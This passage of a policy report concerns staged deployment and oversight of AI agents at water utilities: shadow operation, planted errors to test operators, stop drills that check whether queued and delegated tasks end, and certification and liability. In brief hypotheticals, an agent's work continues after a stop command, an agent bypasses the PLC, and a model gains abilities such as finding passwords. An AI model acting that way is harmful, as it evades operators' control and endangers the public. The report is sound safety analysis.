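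Regulators and lawyers have recognised this difficulty with medical devices. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices built on generative AI. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points to a tension between change plans and systems whose changes are hard to specify in advance. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* makes a similar point about a proposal to add change plans to EU device law, noting that the plans cover only changes a manufacturer can anticipate when it applies and that makers of innovative AI often can't anticipate theirs.

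Experiments also support the objection. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) tested whether updates to language models change only the decisions their developers intend. The developer declares before training which kinds of question the update should affect, and every changed decision outside that area counts as leakage. With a common fine-tuning method, only about 7% to 36% of the decisions changed by updates for a subject or a policy were inside the declared area.

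Average accuracy scores can hide changes in individual decisions. One update meant for medical questions raised accuracy on other subjects by 1.1 percentage points, but it also changed 9.9% of the decisions on those subjects, and 7.7% switched between right and wrong. A utility that compared only average scores would have approved the update as a slight improvement.

A plan can fix the agent's task, the commands it may send and the tests every release must pass, and treat the model as a replaceable part. It then doesn't have to predict what changes inside the model. FDA reviewers likewise look at the finished device. Under the discussion paper, as Hall Render describes it, a manufacturer could measure the device's abilities before approval and repeat the measurements after any change to the model, the prompts or the filters.

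Usama and Qadir support the reply, but only for agents whose outputs resemble decisions, such as picking one option from a list. They trained updates to also copy the old model's decisions on a sample of ordinary questions. Many of these updates passed a statistical test that required 95% of decisions outside the declared area to be preserved. The test took a few hundred to a few thousand unlabelled examples. No update passed in open-ended chat, where processing the requests in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of the answers even when the model stayed the same.

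So the reply works well for an agent that returns a dose or picks one of four commands, but poorly for one that explains the state of the plant to an operator in its own words. This is a reason to keep the channel between model and plant narrow. A utility that rents its model also doesn't control training, when the copying has to happen, but it can still measure how many decisions changed. And 5% is a loose tolerance for a waterworks, since an agent that sets 288 doses a day could change 14 of them and still pass the test.

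A new model can also have abilities that nobody asked for, such as finding passwords, and fixed tests of dosing wouldn't reveal them. So the plan needs tests for unwanted behaviour too, and somebody has to update them as researchers discover new kinds of it.

The pass marks remain the weakest point. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the FDA's paper never discusses how manufacturers should work out pass marks for devices whose outputs vary. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz says the FDA has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. A water regulator has more reason to be reluctant, because one wrong chemical dose could reach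 every customer on the network before monitoring can stop it.

### What suppliers would have to provide

The release procedure depends on information and access that only the model's supplier can provide. The utility needs a version identifier that covers the model's weights, filters and serving software. It also needs warning of changes to any of these, a period when the old and new versions are both available, and prompt reports of faults. Hall Render advises companies that build medical devices on other firms' models to look for similar contract terms, including audit rights and incident plans.

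Suppliers' public commitments cover part of this. OpenAI's dated model versions and Anthropic's notice of model retirements apply to the model but not to filters or serving software. Anthropic published its account of its 2025 serving faults too late to warn anyone.

Some providers' terms restrict what their models can be used for. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions about critical infrastructure without human review. Under those terms, a utility could let the agent recommend a dose but not set one alone, however good the utility's evidence. To let the agent set doses alone, the utility would need a separate agreement or a model it can run itself.

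The FDA asks how device makers could detect changes to a model they rent, and mentions contracts and technical controls. A utility could send the hosted model the same few hundred recorded readings every day and check whether its decisions change. This might catch a change the supplier hasn't announced or a fault the supplier hasn't noticed. It could miss a fault like Anthropic's misrouting if the test requests reached the right servers.

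The FDA is also considering a voluntary "master file", in which a model's supplier would give the regulator confidential information about training, known failures, update commitments and the availability of logs. Device makers could refer to the file in their own applications without seeing it. Submitting a file wouldn't get the model approved for any use, and each manufacturer would still have to show that its own device is safe. For water and power, one such file could serve hundreds of utilities too small to negotiate with an AI company.

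## What would a staged regime at a utility look like, and who would run it?

None of the rules described so far covers how a waterworks should bring in an AI agent by stages. The illustrative scheme below combines practices that aviation, car makers, process plants and grid operators already use. It takes a chlorine-dosing agent from tests on old data to setting the dose by itself. The example works treats river water. Its PLC rejects doses outside 0.5 to 2 milligrams per litre, and a separate shut-off stops the dosing pump if the chlorine level gets too high.

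| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence for entry | What staff monitor | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Offline study | Work on recorded data and a simulator | A hazard assessment and a written operating domain | Failed test cases and wrong tool calls | A release that fails stays here |
| 2. Shadow operation | Read live data and log the dose it would set | 300 clean runs of every test case | Doses the PLC would reject; differences from the operators' doses | A harmful proposal, or a change in the agent's data sources |
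| 3. Advice | Show a dose, which an operator enters by hand | A clean spell in shadow operation; trained operators | How often operators use the advice; planted errors they catch | Operators ignore the advice or follow planted errors |
| 4. Action after approval | Prepare a command, which an operator accepts or rejects | Operators catch nearly all planted errors; a stop drill succeeds | Readings opened before each approval; planted errors caught | Approvals without checks, or a failed stop drill |
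| 5. Independent changes within limits | Set the dose within the PLC's range | A shut-off reliable enough for the agent's error rate; a practised fallback | Rejected doses; chlorine further down the pipe | Six rejected doses in a week, or conditions outside the operating domain |

A planted error is a wrong recommendation that the utility inserts on purpose to see whether operators notice. A block keeps it from reaching the pump. Airports test their X-ray screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags.

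Grid researchers are already building tools for the first stage. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) connects AI agents to a power-system simulator and lists what an industrial version would need, including traceable steps, access rights based on the user's role, and human oversight. The hazard assessment comes from aviation, and the test cases from the release procedure described earlier.

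EASA's latest proposal includes shadow operation, and CISA advises the one-way flow of data out of the plant. Operators on shift don't see the agent's doses at this stage, so that their own doses remain an independent comparison. After four weeks without a harmful proposal, the rule of three still allows a rate of up to three harmful proposals every four weeks. That rate is tolerable for an agent that only gives advice, which a person and the PLC can block, but it would be unacceptable for an agent that controls the pump.

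The advice stage is modelled on GridOptions, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes as one of the first AI decision-support tools in a grid control room. When lines are congested, it offers operators several plans for relieving them, and the operators keep full control. A dosing agent could likewise show two or three doses with the predicted chlorine level for each, so that the operator has to compare them. The scheme counts how often operators use the advice because Swissgrid's staff hardly used the advice they were given at first.

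Stage 4 requires the licensed operator's consent, a rule taken from US nuclear regulation. Stage 5 uses the checker from the Simplex architecture. The count of rejected doses works like a safety performance indicator under UL 4600. The option to withdraw authority in some conditions, such as a flood, while leaving the rest in place comes from California's robotaxi permits.

### What the last stage requires of the shut-off

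The earlier overdose calculation, with the same target and the same one-in-ten chance that the alarm and the operator fail, sets the standard for the shut-off:

overdoses started per year × 0.1 × chance that the shut-off fails = 0.00001 per year

As before, the PLC's limits stop nine in ten of the agent's harmful doses, and conventional faults start another 0.1 overdoses a year. The shut-off must then be good enough for the worst error rate that the agent's record can't rule out with 95% confidence:

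| Record without a harmful proposal | Harmful proposals per plant per year still possible | Overdoses started per year | Shut-off may fail | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plant, three months | 12 | 1.3 | 1 time in 13,000 | SIL 4 |
| One plant, three years | 1 | 0.2 | 1 time in 2,000 | SIL 3 |
| 50 plants, three months | 0.24 | 0.12 | 1 time in 1,200 | SIL 3 |

Designers avoid SIL 4 where they can, and no hosted release is likely to last three years. A single waterworks therefore can't justify stage 5 from its own experience with one release. It would have to pool results with other plants or justify believing that the new release is no worse than the old ones.

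### Where a new release comes in

A first pass through the scheme takes 16 months, with one month offline, three in shadow operation, and six each on advice and approval. A supplier that releases quarterly would replace the model five times in that period. The stage therefore has to be assigned to the job, meaning a particular plant with its operators and limits, and each new release has to requalify for it.

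A new release of the same model restarts at stage 1 and follows the 49-day release procedure described earlier. During the two weeks at the first plant, the agent could run at stage 4 so operators can see how the new release behaves before it acts alone. The second plant would then start without any results from unattended operation at the first.

A security patch needs only the quick tests, but a new task, such as choosing the pump schedule, goes through all five stages at full length. If the daily test readings show a change that the supplier hasn't announced, the agent goes back to shadow operation that day, because the utility no longer knows what it is running.

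### How people use automated advice

Stages 3 and 4 depend on operators rejecting bad doses. In a simulation that resembles this job, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had 56 engineering students supervise the life-support system of a space capsule and deal with faults such as a leaking valve. Some worked by hand. The others had one of three aids:

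- The first diagnosed the fault.
- The second also listed the actions to take.
- The third carried out those actions once the student had confirmed them, as an agent at stage 4 would.

Students with an aid performed better and found the work easier. But over-reliance appeared with all three aids, and students with the most automated one had trouble controlling the system by hand after the aid failed.

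Manzey and colleagues also report that 21% of people followed a wrong diagnosis in one earlier experiment of this type, and 75% did in another. The higher figure comes from *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey. During training, some of the 24 participants saw the aid miss faults, while others only heard that it might fail. The first group became better at noticing faults that raised no alarm, but followed wrong diagnoses as readily as the others. The planted errors at the waterworks should therefore be wrong doses, since practice with missing alarms would not prepare operators for them.

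Experience helps but doesn't solve the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. No utility would keep an agent that was wrong that often, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a control room.

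*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) is the study closest to a real plant. Its 47 participants handled faults in a simulated formaldehyde factory, some with advice from an AI that combined reinforcement learning with an expert-built model of the plant. The AI was not a language model. Participants with AI advice reacted faster, followed the prescribed actions more accurately and reported less workload. They also had lower situational awareness (a weaker grasp of what the plant was doing) and scored lower on overall performance. The two groups recovered the plant about equally often. The abstract claims that the system increased situational awareness, but the comparison between the groups found the opposite. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's advice as optimal, so the experiment doesn't show how participants would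 have handled wrong advice.

Long fieldwork in real control rooms is more encouraging. *Trustworthy AI* (2025) reports from observations and interviews that British air traffic controllers keep refining their sense of when to trust each tool, as a normal part of the job. Participants in the experiments had much less time to learn. A plant operator would fall somewhere in between, with years of experience of the plant but perhaps three months with the current release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping users form accurate expectations of a system's performance, and the utility would have to repeat this after every release.

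### When does approval become a formality?

An agent that proposes a dose every five minutes needs 288 approvals a day. If a proper check takes two minutes, that is more than nine and a half hours of checking a day. Staff won't do that many checks, so the utility should have the agent request approval only when it proposes to change the dose by a meaningful amount.

The approval rate doesn't show whether operators are checking. Suppose one proposal in 10,000 is harmful, which is about one every 35 days. An operator who catches nine in ten of them lets one through about once a year, while an operator who follows wrong advice 75% of the time lets one through every 46 days. Both approve more than 99.9% of all proposals.

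A log of what operators looked at is more informative. In the space-capsule simulation, each reading appears for ten seconds after a click, so the researchers could see whether a student had opened the two to four readings needed to verify most diagnoses. A dosing screen could keep the same record, which would show when an approval was a formality, given without opening any readings. But Manzey and colleagues found signs that some people look at contradictory readings without taking them in, and that others see the contradiction and discount it. Planted errors also test for these failures.

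An operator must catch 29 planted errors in a row to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than one in ten. At one planted error a week, that takes more than half a year for each operator. The test measures the operator more than the model, so much of the result still applies after a new model release, unless the new model makes types of mistakes that the planted errors don't imitate.

A second approver may add little. *Check the box!*, an article on automation bias in hiring, cites a flight-simulation study in which crews were as prone to the bias as people deciding alone. In the same study, participants did better when they learned about the bias and were encouraged to verify the system. Operators could also write down their own dose before they see the agent's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* tested that order with 150 people judging criminal cases. The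 hypothesis was that people who decided first would be less likely to follow wrong advice.

If operators let planted errors through, the utility should stop counting the operators as a layer of protection. The 0.1 in the shut-off formula then rises to 0.75 or 1, and the shut-off has to be up to ten times as reliable.

### Keeping the skill to run the plant by hand

Bainbridge (1983) called it an irony that human operators may matter more as control systems become more advanced. At a plant in stage 5, staff take over when neither the agent nor the conventional controller can control the plant. They would face the hardest conditions of the year after months with little practice.

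Experiments have given different results on how fast automation erodes skill. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people were better at returning to manual control when their aid had acted by itself unless they vetoed it. Those participants had spent more time cross-checking the aid. They had also worked under different time pressure from the others, which makes the result hard to interpret.

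Research on skill decay suggests that even small refreshers help. Each operator could set the dose by hand for one shift a month, with the agent back in shadow operation. This would also give the utility a record of how well its staff choose doses, which it currently lacks.

A single utility can't maintain the supply of trained people. Price (2026) warns in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* that training and career pipelines for essential work could collapse if employers or governments assume that permanent automation is close. A waterworks that stopped hiring trainees in the first year of stage 5 might not notice the loss until its last experienced operators retired.

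### Does a stop command reach work already under way?

Suppose an operator stops the agent at 14:00. The agent has already scheduled a dose change for 14:10, asked a second agent to plan the night's dosing, and queued an order for chemicals. If the stop button only closes the agent's screen, all three go ahead.

Tsipursky (2026), in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, proposes a drill to test whether an agent can be stopped. Staff give a test agent several harmless simulated changes, including some that wait in a queue, and withdraw its permission halfway through. They then check, without relying on the agent's own dashboard, whether the queued actions stopped, the login credentials stopped working, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded these events. The article also recommends that permissions expire at a set time and that any task the agent hands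 on inherit the same limits. It is an opinion piece for broadband operators and gives no results from such drills. Tsipursky makes the same case for waterworks in Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*.

Stopping an agent at a waterworks has two further complications. First, a PLC normally keeps the last set-point it received, so if the agent sent a bad dose at 13:55, that dose stays in place after the agent stops. The stop command therefore also has to hand control of the set-point to the conventional controller. Second, no command can recall water that has already left the works.

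The second complication makes speed important. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review by the Australian research agency CSIRO, recommends that operators measure the full time from the first unsafe behaviour to confirmed containment, including the minutes people spend working out what an alert means and getting permission to act. If this takes 40 minutes at a works that supplies 300 cubic metres an hour, 200 cubic metres of wrongly dosed water will have entered the network. A drill on the night shift would give the most useful figure, because fewer people are there to interpret the alert.

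### Who would certify the agent?

The older industries divide this work differently:

| Industry | Who makes most of the safety findings | Who can refuse | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | The manufacturer, partly through employees who act for the regulator | The regulator, before use | The regulator may know too little about a change, as with MCAS |
| Cars under type approval | The manufacturer, under a procedure that an authority has audited | The authority, before sale and for updates that affect an approval | The manufacturer decides which updates those are |
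| Process plants | The plant's operator, with an independent assessor | Often nobody outside the company | The assessor may work for the same company |

Aviation and the car industry can rely on the manufacturer because one company designs the product, changes it and knows it best. For a dosing agent, that knowledge is spread across three organisations. The model's developer knows what changed in a release. The integrator, which builds the agent, knows its instructions and tools. The utility knows the river, the pipes and the pump. Delegating the findings to any one of them leaves out knowledge that the decision depends on.

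The process-plant model fits best because most of the protection in the five stages comes from the plant's own dose limits, shut-off, fallback and operators. Its weakness is that it has no outside check. In this illustration, the utility would decide on stages 1 to 3 itself, since the agent cannot control the pump before stage 4. An assessor independent of both the utility and the integrator would check the evidence for stage 4. The drinking-water regulator would have to approve stage 5 and could suspend a release of the agent at every site that runs it.

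That regulator would approve the limits, the shut-off and the requalification plan once, much as the FDA approves a change plan for a medical device. It would review a release only if the release fell outside the plan. Most state drinking-water offices would still need staff or contractors who can judge such a plan.

### Who answers for a wrong dose?

Thapa and colleagues find that responsibility for a model's behaviour, for approving updates and for the fallback often stays unclear, because operators have to combine rules on safety, cybersecurity, purchasing and AI that use different terms. Suppose, for example, that a supplier changes a filter without notice, and an older model begins to answer some of the agent's requests. The integrator has instructed the agent to distrust a chlorine analyser whose reading never changes, but the older model doesn't follow that instruction. It proposes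 a chlorine dose of 1.9 milligrams per litre when the water needs 0.8. The operator approves the dose, and the PLC accepts it because it is within the limits.

Each party has a defence. The supplier never promised to keep its filters the same. The integrator tested a different model. The operator had seen thousands of sound proposals, and the utility had bought a product with good test results.

The utility should answer to its customers and the regulator for any failure, whatever its cause, because only the utility can decide not to use the agent. It already does so when the fault lies with a pump or a chemical supplier. It can then recover its costs from the integrator, and the integrator from the supplier, but only if their contracts require notice of every change to the model, filters and serving software, and the risk stays with the utility if the supplier refuses that term.

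Making the shift operator answer for the approval would be a mistake. A utility that knows from experiments how often people follow wrong advice can't reasonably treat each approval as a personal guarantee. Some accountability does help, though. *Check the box!* reports that people in flight simulations relied less on automation when they were responsible for overall performance or accuracy.

### The assessors at the AI companies

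In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators more access to their models. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

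The third arrangement comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September. Reuters reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

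As announced, none of these arrangements covers the use of a model in infrastructure. The assessors and auditors examine the companies that make the models, and none is assigned to check an agent's dose limits or watch a shift approve its proposals. They could still supply evidence that a utility can't collect. An assessor with access like an employee's could confirm that a supplier's version identifiers cover its filters and serving software, or that the supplier tells customers about faults promptly. The utility's own assessor would need to work at the plant. Tsipursky suggests a suitable task, verifying that an agent's access ends when the operator says it does.

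### How far should an agent be allowed to go?

In *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment published on 3 December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that US infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. Infrastructure needs AI, AI needs power and water, and as AI displaces staff, fewer people remain who could step in or reverse course. They want established resilience practices applied now, before changes become too costly. Within the five-stage scheme, their argument is strongest against dismantling the conventional controller. A utility that removes it to save on maintenance can no longer return from stage 5 to an earlier stage, even if its documents still describe how.

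Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment" as the default for high-risk, safety-critical or irreversible actions. They define it as deliberately limiting an AI system's authority, its connections and the harm it can cause, through measures such as narrow permissions, isolation, a way to roll back, and human approval. Stage 5 meets most of this definition, but the agent no longer asks for approval. A utility cannot recall water that has left the works, so a strict reading would keep a dosing agent at stage 4. The experiments on approval weaken the case for that reading, because a tired operator may be a worse safeguard than a tested dose limit. The recommendation also rests on a review of published work, not on a trial comparing bounded and unbounded systems at a plant.

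Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, reach a similar position from crisis management. They argue that AI copes with the kinds of uncertainty represented in its training but struggles with cascading failures that go beyond them. For the same reason, the waterworks scheme withdraws the agent's authority when the river leaves the operating domain. Operators then have to take over when the plant is hardest to run, which is another reason for the monthly practice.

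Others would keep language models out of control altogether, and CISA comes close to this when it advises against using them for safety decisions. Their case is strong for chlorine dosing. A conventional controller already does the job by adjusting the dose to flow and measured chlorine, so an agent could save some chemicals and perhaps react sooner to a change in the river, but it would also create new ways to poison a town. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, is less absolute and wants operators to be able to see what is happening on their control networks before they add AI. Lee runs Dragos, which sells industrial cybersecurity, and so has a commercial interest in that order. The order is still sensible, because a utility that can't see the traffic on its network can't tell whether an agent has bypassed the PLC.

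Slow approval can also cause harm. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report by the OT Cyber Coalition based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, says that attackers already use AI to find weaknesses in industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can respond. Some of its 18 recommendations would help operators use AI for defence. In operations, an approval step can also remove the benefit of using AI, because an operator may take longer to check a good decision than the situation allows.

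A rough calculation shows when installing an agent everywhere at once is worth the risk. Suppose 50 waterworks each have one dangerous dosing error every 20 years, and a new agent would halve that rate. Delaying the agent by a year would then allow 1.25 more errors. If the agent instead has a flaw that causes a dangerous dose every 100 days at each site, and the utilities need 30 days to find it, installing it everywhere at once would cause 15 errors. Skipping the stages reduces the expected number of errors only if the chance of such a flaw is below about 8%. Establishing that from experience would take about 37 releases in a row without such a flaw, or nine years of quarterly updates.

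The stages should be longest where a mistake can't be undone and a conventional controller already works well. A bad outage report or a wasteful pump schedule is usually easy to correct, so months of shadow operation may not be worthwhile for those tasks.

### Utilities without specialist staff

Most American community water systems serve fewer than 3,300 people, and some have one or two operators. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a 2024 workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists differences in resources among its findings. The five stages would widen those differences. If an engineer needs 20 days to requalify each release, four releases a year take 80 working days, about a third of a full-time job, which a utility with three employees can't spare.

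A hundred small utilities could share the work if they used the same agent and the same tests. A state agency or a water association could run stage 1 once for all of them, which would take less than one working day per utility a year, and collect the results of shadow operation. US rural water associations already send travelling specialists to small systems, so part of the organisation exists. Each utility would still have to set its own dose limits, watch the agent on its own river and practise the stop drill, because nobody can do these elsewhere.

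Sharing also means that if the association's engineers misjudge a release, the mistake affects a hundred towns, so they too would need a staggered rollout. Small systems that can't take part can stay at the advice stage or keep their present controller, which is cheaper. A plant that nobody can run by hand for a week should not go beyond the advice stage, however good the agent's record is elsewhere.
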